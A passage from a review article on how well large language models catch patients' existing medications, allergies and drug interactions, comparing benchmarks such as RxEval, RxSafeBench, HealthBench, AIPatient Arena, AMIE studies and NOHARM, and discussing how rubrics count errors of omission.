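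Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-5 Mini without the patient profile. Its F1 fell by 8.4 points, from 71.3 to 62.9, and its exact match fell from 42.7% to 33.2%. So this model uses the profile, unlike the untrained models in MedGuardBench, whose accuracy hardly changed without one. But the profile contains diagnoses, allergies and the reason for admission as well as the home medicines, and nobody removed the medicines alone. The medication list therefore contributed roughly 8.4 points at most, and could have contributed much less. Even without a profile, GPT-5 Mini scored twice as high as random guessing, so it could answer much of the test from the timeline and the options.

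### Repeating the allergy list

Some of the errors look like oversights. GPT-5.4 chose the blood thinner enoxaparin for a patient with a recorded allergy to heparin, a closely related drug. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose concentrated glucose for a patient whose blood sugar was already high.

Chen and colleagues tested whether such errors come from poor reading or poor knowledge in two of Google's cheaper models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They collected the 137 cases in which one of these models had selected a drug from the patient's allergy list, then asked each question again with that list copied word for word to the end of the prompt. In 117 of the 137 cases (85.4%), the model no longer selected any drug on the list. The results were similar for the two models, with 59 of 70 and 58 of 67 cases corrected.

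The copied list added no new facts, so the models must have had enough information to follow it the first time. Most of these errors were therefore probably failures to use information in the input. This is the best evidence so far that a model can overlook a short, plain, safety-critical list.

It is weaker evidence about drug interactions, because an allergy entry names the drug to avoid, while a warfarin entry doesn't mention levofloxacin. The model has to take the warfarin into account and supply the interaction from its training. Repeating the medication list might keep the model from overlooking the warfarin without making it any more likely to supply the interaction.

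The probe also both moved the list close to the answer and signalled that the list was important. Chen and colleagues didn't repeat another part of the profile for comparison, so the two effects can't be separated. They started from questions that the models had already got wrong, and the models might have answered a few of those correctly after any change to the wording. They don't report whether the repeated list made the models reject safe drugs too. The probe also left out the strongest models, which made similar mistakes.

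The 137 cases also don't give an error rate. Gemini 3 Flash's 70 errors are 4.5% of all questions, but many questions probably offered no drug that the patient was allergic to. The rate must be higher among the questions that did, but the published numbers aren't enough to estimate it.

### The man on warfarin, as a test question

MIMIC-IV's terms forbid printing real records, so Chen and colleagues wrote a synthetic example whose patient closely resembles the man with pneumonia described earlier. The hospital stops his warfarin on admission, but two days later his INR is still 2.3, so the drug hasn't worn off.

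The answer key marks levofloxacin 750 mg by mouth as correct and restarting the warfarin as wrong. Both judgements may be sensible. But the model has to reply with letters only, so it can't mention the bleeding risk or ask for another INR test, and a model could get full marks on all of RxEval without ever warning a patient. The options also leave out the dosing interval, so the answer doesn't show whether the model would give him the tablet every 24 or every 48 hours.

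The answer key also counts enoxaparin as correct, although the timeline shows him already on heparin injections and contains no order to stop them. Taken literally, this would give him two closely related blood thinners on top of the remaining warfarin. The example illustrates the risk of treating whatever the doctor ordered as correct, though the patient is invented, so this isn't an error in any real question.

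RxEval hardly tests the other kind of omission, in which a needed home medicine is left out of the plan. An LLM sorted the orders at each moment into new decisions, continued home medicines and routine items such as vaccines, and Chen and colleagues kept only moments with at least one new decision. A home medicine therefore counts as a right answer only if the doctor reordered it at the same moment as a new decision, as with the man's gout and blood pressure tablets in the synthetic case. A model that tends to leave out home medicines would seldom lose marks for it.

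### Length, position and clutter

RxEval's timelines average 7.7 events early in a stay and 30.7 late. From early to late, Gemini 3 Flash's F1 falls from 75.1 to 68.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 77.8 to 76.1, while GPT-5's doesn't fall. But late decisions may be harder for reasons unrelated to timeline length.

*ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions about 976 pregnancies at a Chinese hospital. Each question came in three versions that required the same decision but supplied either the key facts alone, that day's records, or the full history, which averaged about 30,800 tokens. All 17 models did worse with the full history than with the key facts, by 7.6 to 22.7 percentage points. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, dropped from 79.1% to 68.7%. Accuracy also fell as histories got longer.

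Fourteen of the 17 models did even worse with only that day's records than with the full history, so sending less of the record is not a simple fix. The key-facts version is easier because it is shorter and somebody has already decided which facts matter. Searching the record seems to recover part of the lost accuracy. Three Qwen3.5 models averaged about 75% with the key facts, 59.6% when they read the full history straight through, and 64.2% when they could search it repeatedly. These records contain few medicines, about three entries per decision on average, so the results are about reading records in general.

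Adding text to a record doesn't always do harm. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) padded 300 hospital records until as much as half of each was filler, then had models summarize the stay. The models' summaries were about as good as before when the filler was copied notes and boilerplate, but slightly worse when it was AI-written summaries of the earlier notes. When these filler summaries made up half the record, another LLM rated the main model's accuracy 0.4 to 0.5 points lower on a five-point scale than with the same amount of ordinary filler. The effect is small, about half the normal variation between two runs, but all seven models' summaries also became less similar to the doctors' own. Rewording the copied notes made no difference, so the cause was the content of the AI-written filler, not its style or length.

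Misleading content has a clearer effect than the amount of text. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added to each exam question one irrelevant sentence that used a term from a wrong answer. In one question, a confused man smells of alcohol, and the added sentence mentions that a friend of his aunt carries candy for low blood sugar. GPT-4o wrongly diagnosed the man with low blood sugar. Such sentences cut accuracy by as much as 17.9 percentage points. General-purpose open models lost about 11 points on average and commercial ones fewer than 4. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information had no significant effect.

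Leading models may be fairly resistant to irrelevant text that doesn't point to a particular wrong answer. In a chest X-ray test in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), adding up to five unrelated earlier reports, such as one on a knee, lowered scores only slightly. GPT-5's score fell from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85.

A fact's position in the text may matter too. Language models often use the beginning and end of a long input better than the middle, an effect called "lost in the middle". Basu (2026), in *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, looked for this effect in 2,196 answers to questions about real patient records. Accuracy was 59.5% when the answer appeared 20% to 30% of the way through the record and 37.6% when it was 70% to 80% of the way through.

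That gap of 21.9 points exaggerates the effect of position. It compares the best of ten positions with the worst, and neither is in the middle, which Basu defines as 30% to 70%. Average accuracy was only two points lower in the middle (43.2%) than outside it (45.2%). Basu also didn't move the same facts between positions, so each position had different questions, some no doubt harder than others.

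A more basic problem with that data is that some of the facts may never have reached the models. The models were old, such as a GPT-4 with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, and the records averaged about 78,000. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-Poro-2-70B answered 92.6% of questions correctly on the shortest quarter of the records but 6.2% on the longest quarter, because the longest records exceeded its input limit. Llama-3.1-70B fell only from 96.4% to 93.8%.

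If the software cuts off the page that lists a patient's warfarin, the model never receives it, and reading the rest more carefully would not help. A doctor who sent the whole record and gets an answer that leaves out the warfarin will assume that the model overlooked it. To prevent this in RxEval, Chen and colleagues cut the oldest events from the timeline when a record was too long for a model, and always kept the profile.

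None of these experiments tested whether moving a medication list within the record changes the prescription. They make it plausible that a model misses a drug on the eleventh line of an old discharge letter more often than one at the top of the page, but they don't show how much more often.

### Consultations with a built-in clash

*RxSafeBench* has 2,443 simulated consultations, 1,380 with a drug interaction and 1,063 with a contraindication, such as an illness that makes a drug unsafe. After each consultation, the model chooses among three drugs. One treats the complaint safely, one treats it but is unsafe given the patient's medicines or condition, and one is unrelated to the complaint. GPT-4 chose the right drug in only 30% of the interaction cases.

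Random guessing would score 33%. On the interaction cases, the eight models averaged 28.2%, and only DeepSeek-R1 beat that baseline, with 38.1%. The models did better on contraindications, where they averaged 44.2% and the best model scored 59.3%.

A model that knew which drugs treat the complaint but nothing about interactions would be choosing between two options, and would score about 50% by chance. The models scored lower, so something must have drawn them toward wrong answers. Perhaps the drug that interacted with the patient's medicines was often the standard treatment, and the models chose it without considering what the patient already took, which would be the omission the test was meant to find.

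But the answer key could also be wrong. To find a safe option, the researchers searched their database for drugs with the same use and accepted any whose entry didn't list that interaction. Such a drug might still be a poor treatment or interact with something else. GPT-4 then scored the cases for realism and accuracy, and the highest-scoring ones went into the test. The published accuracies don't show which of the two wrong options the models chose, so we can't tell from them whether the key or the models were at fault. Seven of the eight models scored below chance, which makes the key at least as suspect as the models, and the 30% is poor evidence of how often GPT-4 would overlook an interaction in practice.

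### Answers in free text

*Evaluation of the Accuracy and Reliability of Responses Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (Ordak, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots on 20 published reports of patients harmed by a drug interaction. In May 2025, the researchers gave each chatbot the patients' histories and let it answer questions in its own words. The first question didn't mention an interaction, so the chatbot had to recognize one from the symptoms and the drug list. The second asked how to change the treatment. Specialists scored the answers from 0 to 10.

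ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Advanced 2.0 did significantly worse on the second question than on the first, but DeepSeek did not. So a model can recognize that two drugs have interacted and still give poor advice about which to stop, what dose to reduce or what antidote to use. All four chatbots scored 83% to 86% on questions from a Polish specialist exam for hospital pharmacists, so their exam results did not reveal this weakness.

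One patient was an eight-year-old boy with pneumonia and asthma. He took a liquid steroid that contained 5% alcohol, and his face flushed after he received the antibiotic ceftriaxone through a drip about two and a half hours later. The cause was a reaction between the antibiotic and the alcohol, but ChatGPT-3.5's answer was a staphylococcal infection, with an allergy to ceftriaxone as a second possibility. The answer scored 3 out of 10. The boy's first doctors had also diagnosed an allergy. A drug list would probably not have helped them much, because the medicine's name did not mention the alcohol.

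These patients were already ill from the interaction, so their symptoms gave a clue that a doctor about to prescribe would not have. This makes the first question easier in one respect than checking for interactions before prescribing, but it is harder in another because doctors tend to publish unusual cases.

In *The Role of Large Language Models in Hormonal Contraception Consultation*, Psilopatis, Emons and Zwimpfer (2026) report the best result of any study in this group. In January 2026, they gave ten short invented cases to the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini and to OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for clinicians. Each case ended with "How would you consult this patient?" Two gynecologists compared the answers with the points that guidelines treat as essential for safety. All three tools covered every essential point in all ten cases.

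Only one of the ten cases involves a drug interaction. A 33-year-old woman takes lamotrigine for epilepsy and wants hormonal contraception. Estrogen makes the body clear lamotrigine faster, so its level can fall and her seizures can return. All three tools raised this without being asked about it. This is direct evidence that current chatbots can volunteer a warning, but only for one well-known pair of drugs, in a case that mentions only one existing medicine.

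### Intensive care in 2023

Early models did far worse on a harder task. *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (Chase, Most and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 in autumn 2023 on seven intensive-care cases written for the study. The cases included home and current medicines, and each model had to produce a complete new medication list. Seven pharmacists reviewed every list, giving 49 reviews per model. They found a potentially life-threatening recommendation in 16.3% of the reviews for GPT-4, 28.6% for Llama 2, 38.8% for GPT-3.5 and 57.1% for Claude 2. One model recommended 250 mL of a highly concentrated salt solution to treat high pressure in the skull, when the usual dose is 30 mL.

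The pharmacists disagreed about what was life-threatening. All eight warnings about GPT-4 concerned its lists for three cases, and the other 13 reviews of those lists contained no such warning.

When the models mishandled existing medicines, they typically did so by copying them into the new plan. They kept a muscle relaxant for a patient who didn't have the stiffness it treats, and they repeated the current rate of a blood pressure drip when they should have set a target pressure. These models and their percentages are long out of date, but newer models are still worth checking for copying. A doctor who sees all the old medicines in a new plan may assume that the model evaluated each one, when it may only have copied the list.

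### Why the results differ so much

Much of the gap between a perfect score on contraception and an exact match below 50% in RxEval comes from the tasks. The woman's lamotrigine appears in a description of a few words, beside the request for contraception. In RxEval, a home medicine is one line in a median of 3,111 tokens, among lab values and old orders that also bear on the choice. The contraception cases follow published guidelines closely, while RxEval's wrong options are designed around details of one patient's record. RxEval's scoring is also stricter, because one extra drug rules out an exact match. An answer about contraception passes if it includes the essential points, whatever else it contains.

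Ten cases are also too few to reliably reveal occasional errors. The 95% confidence interval for each tool's score runs from about 72% to 100%. A tool that missed an essential point in 5% of cases would still score perfectly on ten cases 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A tool with a perfect score could therefore still miss essential points often enough to harm many patients if millions of people used it.

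Model age explains some of the remaining differences. GPT-5 scores almost 13 F1 points higher than GPT-4o in RxEval, and the worst results in this group come from models from 2023 and 2024. But the two Gemini Flash models that ignored allergy lists date from 2025, and GPT-5.4 made the same kind of mistake in 2026.

None of these studies changed a single home medicine and left the rest of the record alone, which would be a more direct test. The researchers could give a model the pneumonia case twice, once with warfarin on the list and once without, and compare the answers. Levofloxacin might be the right drug both times, in which case a multiple-choice test would show no difference. In free text, the answer for the man on warfarin should also include an INR test.

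## Conversations in which the model must ask what the patient takes

RxEval and similar tests include the patient's medicines somewhere in the input, but people who type a question into a chatbot often leave them out. The model can then avoid a dangerous recommendation only by asking what the person takes or by giving an answer that is safe for nearly everyone.

### A painkiller for a sore knee

In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old woman has taken the blood thinner apixaban for four years because of an irregular heartbeat. Her knee has hurt since she spent the weekend gardening, and she asks a chatbot which painkiller works best. She doesn't mention the apixaban because she doesn't think it has anything to do with her knee. Ibuprofen is a reasonable suggestion for many people with a strained knee, but it can damage the stomach lining and makes blood clot less easily, so taking it with apixaban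 can cause serious bleeding.

Suppose the chatbot immediately recommends ibuprofen, taken with food. Most users get a usable answer in one message, but the woman shouldn't follow this advice, and nothing in it would make her hesitate.

The chatbot could add a general caution, such as "check with your doctor or pharmacist if you take other medicines". That takes a few seconds to read, but she would still have to realize that apixaban matters here and then call somebody about a sore knee. A caution that names blood thinners would be much better and needs no extra message. But ibuprofen also interacts with lithium, some antidepressants and several blood pressure drugs, so a full list would soon be too long for most people to read.

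The third option is to ask, "Do you take any other medicines, such as a blood thinner, or anything you buy without a prescription?" The woman replies that she takes apixaban, so the chatbot can suggest paracetamol (acetaminophen) instead. But every user has to send another message, and some will give up.

In an invented example, 1,000 people ask about a painkiller and 30 of them take a blood thinner. An immediate answer gives all 30 the wrong advice. If the answer includes a general caution and a third of them act on it, 20 are still at risk. If the model first asks what they take and nine in ten mention the blood thinner, three are at risk. Asking protects 17 more people than the caution does and adds 1,000 messages, or about 59 for each additional person protected. That seems worthwhile to avoid a possible stomach bleed, although it depends on how many people leave without replying.

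Pharmacists already ask patients what they take. *Enhancing Self-Care Consultation Skills in Pharmacy Education* describes a set of questions called WWHAM as widely used by community pharmacists in the UK. *Using simulated patient methodology to assess sick day guidance in community pharmacy* lists them: who the medicine is for, what the symptoms are, how long they have lasted, what action the person has taken, and which medications are in use. A full interview can be much longer; in *Pharmacist-led responses to headache and insomnia symptoms*, the researchers' checklist had 11 history questions for headache. Few chatbot users would tolerate 11 questions before getting a recommendation, so a chatbot has to pick the one or two that matter most. Before it recommends a painkiller, one of those should be which medicines the person already takes.

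The model has slightly less reason to ask what the patient takes when a doctor is asking on the patient's behalf, because the doctor may have already checked the medication list and find the question a nuisance. An answer that states its exception ("ibuprofen, unless she takes a blood thinner") may serve a doctor better, because a doctor knows how to apply it.

### Why a model may answer at once

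One likely reason is that the woman's question looks complete even though a fact is missing. Many web pages also answer the same question for an average reader.

Training may add to this. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further to produce the kind of replies that raters score highly. If raters judge each reply by itself, a full answer will tend to look more helpful than a question. The benefit of asking the woman about her medicines only appears in the chatbot's next message, which the rater may never see.

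*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested parts of this explanation. The researchers used new prompts and further training to turn Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash into a chatbot that seeks out missing context. Developers can therefore change a model's habit of answering at once. The team then had 130 people discuss their own health questions with both the new chatbot and the original, in random order. Participants rated the new one as more helpful, more efficient and better tailored to them, and its questions as more relevant. In earlier interviews, participants valued the questions even when the answer came several turns later, and one version of the chatbot had to ask at least four.

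These results count against the idea that users simply dislike questions. They don't rule out the training explanation, because the participants rated whole conversations rather than single replies. The ratings may also have been affected by the new chatbot's different screen layout, which showed its best answer so far in a separate column while it asked for more details. That layout could be a poor design for the woman with the sore knee, who might read "ibuprofen" and never answer the question.

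Sayres and colleagues measured what users thought of the conversations, but not whether the advice was safe or whether medicines came up. Researchers could test the training explanation directly by training two copies of a model, one on ratings of single replies and one on ratings of whole conversations, and counting how often each asks about medicines. To test whether the question looks complete, they could add "I'm on a few tablets" to it and see whether the model then asks which ones. None of the studies in this section ran either test.

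### Giving points for a question

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in May 2025, can give a model credit for asking questions. One of its themes, context seeking, covers conversations where important information is missing. The test has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote the scoring criteria, each of which adds or subtracts points. Another model checks each reply against the criteria, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum.

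Under a hypothetical set of criteria for the sore knee, a reply earns 8 points for asking about other medicines, 4 for suggesting paracetamol and 3 for explaining when to see a doctor, and loses 6 for recommending ibuprofen without conditions. The maximum score is 15.

| Reply | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends ibuprofen, explains when to see a doctor | 3 − 6 = −3 | −20% |
| Suggests paracetamol, explains when to see a doctor, doesn't ask | 4 + 3 = 7 | 47% |
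| Only asks about other medicines | 8 | 53% |
| Asks, suggests paracetamol meanwhile, explains when to see a doctor | 15 | 100% |

The second and third replies get about the same total score, even though only one of them would reveal the apixaban. When HealthBench came out, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% overall and GPT-4o scored 32%. Both models are now old, and neither figure measures how often the model asked about medicines. In *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*, Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize scores for whole conversations because they don't show at which turn the conversation went wrong.

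### What people leave out

A model wouldn't need to ask if people volunteered everything relevant. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized study of how well people and chatbots work together, with 1,298 UK adults. Participants read medical scenarios and imagined being the patient at home, then named the relevant conditions and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups were each given one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

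When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

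In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 65.7% to 73.2% of the conversations, depending on the model, or about 69% on average. So roughly 26 percentage points of the loss occurred before the model had named the condition, and at least another 34 occurred between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Missing information can explain only the first part of the loss, because in the second part the condition had already come up.

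Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One participant held back information on purpose to test whether the chatbot's suggestions were right. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of conversations with an incomplete first message is wide, from about 36% to 70%.

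"People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," Bean says in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). He says doctors, by contrast, are trained to ask.

The trial is only indirect evidence about medicines. Participants had to identify a condition and decide where to seek help, not choose a drug, and the researchers didn't record whether medicines came up. Participants also had the patient's details in writing, whereas a real patient has to think to mention the apixaban without being asked, which could make omissions more common. But people know their own tablets better than an invented patient's history, and have more reason to be careful. The models tested date from 2024, and current ones may ask more questions.

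Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating the participants. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not show which scenarios real people would find hard. Most tests of medical conversation use simulated patients, which are cheap but may be much better than real patients at giving a model the information it needs.

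### How often models ask

In *AIPatient Arena*, Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026) came closest to counting how often models fail to ask what a patient takes. They built simulated patients from the hospital records of 437 adults and had 12 models play the doctor. The prompt told each model to act as an experienced clinician in a structured outpatient consultation and to ask one question at a time. After at most 15 turns, the model had to give a diagnosis and recommend drugs. GPT-5 then checked each consultation for a fixed list of failures, including omitting the patient's past medical history.

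| Model | Consultations that omitted past medical history | Overall score, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.2% | 3.47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | 3.76 |
| GPT-5 | 87.1% | 3.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.2% | 3.63 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 65.8% | 3.51 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 61.8% | 3.57 |

GPT-5.5 had the best overall score of the 12 models but omitted the patient's history second most often. It repeated a question in only 1.1% of consultations, so repetition didn't use up its turns. It may have used them to ask about current symptoms. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, repeated itself in 52.0% of consultations but omitted the history least often.

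The published rates of 62% to 95% are for missed past medical history and don't count medicines separately, so they don't show how often models fail to get a medication list. A model might ask about medicines but not past illnesses, or learn about the medicines by asking about the illnesses. Still, models that skip past illnesses so often are unlikely to ask about medicines reliably.

The rates also depend on GPT-5's judgement. Medical experts reviewed its assessments of 120 consultations and mostly agreed, giving median ratings of at least 4.2 out of 5. But they saw each assessment before rating it, which makes agreement more likely, and their review covered only four of the 12 models, not including GPT-5.5.

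Models that omitted the history more often did not always recommend more dangerous drugs. GPT-5's drug recommendations passed the safety check in 90.7% of cases, against 61.1% for Google's MedGemma, which omitted the history less often (69.2%). A model's knowledge of drugs may affect safety more than the number of questions it asks. GPT-5 was also the judge, so it may have scored its own recommendations too leniently.

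Niu and colleagues also separately analyzed 190 cases in which the conversation contained enough information for a diagnosis. Scores for diagnosis were 0.15 to 0.28 points higher in these cases, while scores for medication safety hardly changed (−0.02 to 0.08). Niu and colleagues suggest that safe prescribing depends on further abilities, such as recognizing contraindications. A simpler possible reason is that enough information for a diagnosis may not be enough for a prescription. For example, a doctor can correctly diagnose a strained knee without knowing that the patient takes apixaban.

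Proniakin and colleagues had one LLM play the doctor and another the patient, used two LLM judges to find mistakes, and turned the mistakes into short test questions. The mistakes that medical experts confirmed include not asking about other prescriptions, over-the-counter drugs or supplements.

A model can still give unsafe advice after it learns what a patient takes. In one conversation, a patient with anxiety says he takes ibuprofen and wants to avoid bad interactions. The model playing the doctor proposes sertraline or a similar antidepressant and tells him there are no major interactions, although taking ibuprofen with these antidepressants raises the risk of bleeding in the stomach and gut.

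Their scores are weak evidence of how common such mistakes are, because the test kept only questions on which GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had repeated the mistake. The best of the 12 models tested, GPT-5.2, got 53% right. Experts accepted 215 (72%) of the 299 mistakes they reviewed. For the rest, they rejected either the mistake or the test question made from it. So LLM judges can report mistakes that doctors don't recognize, which is another reason to be cautious about the rates from AIPatient Arena.

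### A system built to take histories

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a chatbot designed to interview patients. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) tested an early version on 149 scenarios in which actors played the patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because AMIE interviewed real patients, by text chat, up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. One hundred patients finished the chat, and the analysis covers the 98 who also attended the appointment.

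AMIE had no access to health records, so it had to ask patients about their medicines and medical history. Three physicians rated each conversation on several items, including medication history. The median rating for that item was favorable or very favorable for 90 of the 98 patients, neutral for three and unfavorable for one. The other four fall into a category that combines "cannot rate", "does not apply" and "did not perform this". AMIE may not have asked those four about medicines, but it probably asked the great majority of patients. Ratings for past medical history were similar, with 91 favorable or very favorable.

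These ratings measure how thoroughly and professionally AMIE asked, not whether it got a complete list. Nobody compared the medicines that patients mentioned with the clinic's or pharmacy's records, so the score would not have dropped if a patient forgot to mention the apixaban. The Canadian study of hospital admissions found that doctors who ask patients directly also miss regular medicines.

The patients were also easier than average because they were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer, and about half were under 50, while more than half of the clinic's usual urgent care patients were over 60. Physicians who watched the chats live reported that older patients, for whom a complete medication list matters most, often took longer, partly because their lists were long.

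AMIE's underlying model had no special medical training. It was Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations and then Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same model that Sayres and colleagues used as their untuned baseline. AMIE differs in the software around the model, which takes the conversation through set phases, including one for history, and keeps a running summary of the patient that lists missing information. Before AMIE suggests any diagnosis, it tells the patient what it has understood and asks for corrections, which gives a patient who forgot to mention a medicine another chance to do so.

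AMIE also wrote a treatment plan for each patient, which neither the patient nor the doctor saw. Physicians who didn't know who had written each plan rated overall safety favorably for 91 of AMIE's plans and 93 of the clinic doctors' plans. They didn't score drug interactions separately, so the ratings don't show whether AMIE's plans took into account the medicines patients had mentioned.

AIPatient Arena also told its models to take a history, yet its results look far worse. The 15-turn limit may have forced its models to skip topics, and they had no software that tracked missing information. The scoring also differed, with GPT-5 searching for specific failures and the physicians in Boston giving an overall rating. Scoring both sets of transcripts the same way would show how much of the gap is due to this difference. The most useful count would be how often the model asked about prescriptions,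 over-the-counter drugs and supplements before it recommended anything.

### When the answer is vague

Asking once what a patient takes may not be enough. In AIPatient Arena, the models failed to follow up on uncertain answers in 90% to 99% of consultations. This was the most common failure for nearly every model, including those that took the best histories.

Suppose the woman with the sore knee replies that she takes "a heart tablet, something beginning with A". That could be apixaban, but also amlodipine, atenolol or amiodarone. If a chatbot accepts this answer and recommends ibuprofen, asking the question has not made her any safer. It needs to ask for the name on the box, unless it can get that from her health record.

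*Medication counseling with large language models* (2026) describes a system for choosing emergency contraceptive pills. The system compares the customer's words with a database of medicines, illnesses and allergies, and asks the customer again when several entries match. An earlier version, in which the model interpreted the customer's words without the database, often made mistakes when entries were similar, such as potato starch and corn starch.

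## Expert-scored consultations and how omissions are counted

A chatbot that gets a patient's complete medication list still has to include the right warnings in its answer. To count missing warnings, an evaluator must first decide what a complete answer contains. RxEval avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions, but doctors and patients mostly get free text, where nothing shows that a warning is missing.

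The usual method is a rubric, a list of actions that experts think the case calls for. For each action, the experts rate how much harm the patient could suffer if an answer leaves it out. A grader then checks the answer against the list. A missing action is an error of omission, and an inappropriate or harmful recommendation is an error of commission.

A medication omission can show up as an error of omission or an error of commission. If a model recommends levofloxacin to a man on warfarin and doesn't mention an INR test, the missing test is an error of omission. If it recommends ibuprofen to a woman on apixaban, the ibuprofen is an error of commission. A count of errors of omission would include only the first of these medication omissions.

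### How NOHARM scores an answer

The largest test of this kind is NOHARM, which Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) introduced in *First, do NOHARM* and greatly expanded in 2026. Its 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, are based on electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. Physicians rewrote the consultations to hide the patients' identities, and specialists approved the resulting cases.

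The team built the rubrics in three steps:

1. Eight LLMs proposed actions that a doctor might take in each case, both good and bad. This produced 17,278 suggestions.
2. A physician used LLMs to help merge the duplicates, which left 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case.
3. Three board-certified physicians, including at least two specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings.

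A rating of 7 or more means an answer should include the action, and a rating of 3 or less means it should not. The rating's distance from the midpoint determines how severe an error is and how much it counts in the score.

| Rating | Severity of the error | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (leaving it out) or 1 (recommending it) | severe | 24 |
| 8 or 2 | moderate | 8 |
| 7 or 3 | mild | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | none, because the benefit is uncertain | 1/3 |

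An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it so. If two of them gave an INR test a 9 and the third gave it an 8, leaving it out would be a moderate error, with a third of the weight of a severe one. Wu and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and chose one that kept the ranking of models stable. The weights do not reflect a medical judgment that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

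The two parts of the main score are

severity-weighted recall = weight of the appropriate actions in the answer ÷ weight of all appropriate actions in the rubric

and precision, the weighted share of the answer's recommendations that experts rated appropriate. Precision covers only recommendations that match something in the rubric. The final score is F1, as in RxEval. A partly correct action, such as the right drug at a different dose, gets half credit.

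### Three answers about the man on warfarin

Suppose the man's doctor asks how to treat his pneumonia. An invented rubric has four appropriate actions, with NOHARM's weights:

- prescribe levofloxacin 750 mg every 48 hours (24)
- repeat the INR test within a few days (8)
- explain which symptoms need urgent care (8)
- repeat the chest X-ray in six weeks (1)

Answer A omits only the INR test, and Answer B omits only the X-ray. Answer C includes all four actions but gives levofloxacin every 24 hours, which is too often for his kidneys, so it gets half credit for the drug. The table shows each answer's recall under this rubric and two variants of it.

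| Answer | INR test rated moderate | INR test rated severe | INR test not in the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no INR test | 33/41 = 80% | 33/57 = 58% | 33/33 = 100% |
| B: no X-ray | 40/41 = 98% | 56/57 = 98% | 32/33 = 97% |
| C: levofloxacin too often | 29/41 = 71% | 45/57 = 79% | 21/33 = 64% |

Answer A never mentions the warfarin, but its recall under the first rubric is 80%. If it contains nothing inappropriate, its precision is 100% and its F1 is 89%. Under a rubric without an INR item, A gets a perfect score and scores higher than B, even though B is the answer that would protect the man from a bleed. B's advice to test the INR earns no credit because it matches no item in that rubric.

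An item like this could easily be missing from a real rubric. NOHARM's actions began as suggestions from LLMs, so an interaction that all eight models overlooked would have produced no item. Physicians checked that each listed action was plausible, but the published method doesn't include a step where they added actions the models had missed. Specialists did review each case's recommended care for completeness, which may have caught some gaps. Still, this method is worst at detecting mistakes that all the models make.

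In the paper's sample case, a 68-year-old woman takes dabrafenib and trametinib for advanced melanoma. She had a severe reaction to an infusion of another cancer drug, nivolumab, and her doctor asks whether she can continue nivolumab. GPT-5.5 recommends cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The grader found no errors in the answer, although the abridged text in the paper doesn't mention dabrafenib or trametinib. That grade may well be right, because the question is about nivolumab, but it isn't evidence that the model accounted for her other drugs.

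NOHARM also includes 1,000 variants of its cases, ten for each. A specialist chose them from 20 changes that an LLM had suggested, such as an extra illness in the patient's history, accepting only those that didn't change the right answer. All the models did worse on the variants, so irrelevant details affected their advice.

This design excludes variants in which an added medicine changes the correct treatment, and these matter most for testing drug interactions. For example, the specialist would have had to reject a variant that added warfarin to a pneumonia patient's list. The variants can therefore show whether irrelevant details affect a model's answer, but not whether it misses a relevant drug. Physicians could also edit medication lists when they disguised the original consultations, if the lists weren't pertinent.

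### What the 80% figure counts

The main analysis covers 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model fetches passages from reference sources and then answers from them. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates, with no significant differences among them. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

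Doing nothing omits every appropriate action and recommends nothing harmful, so a severe omission was possible only in the 37% of cases where doing nothing counted as a severe error. If all of the best system's severe errors were omissions, it made them in about 8% of those cases (2.9 ÷ 37). On the same assumption, the worst system made them in about two thirds.

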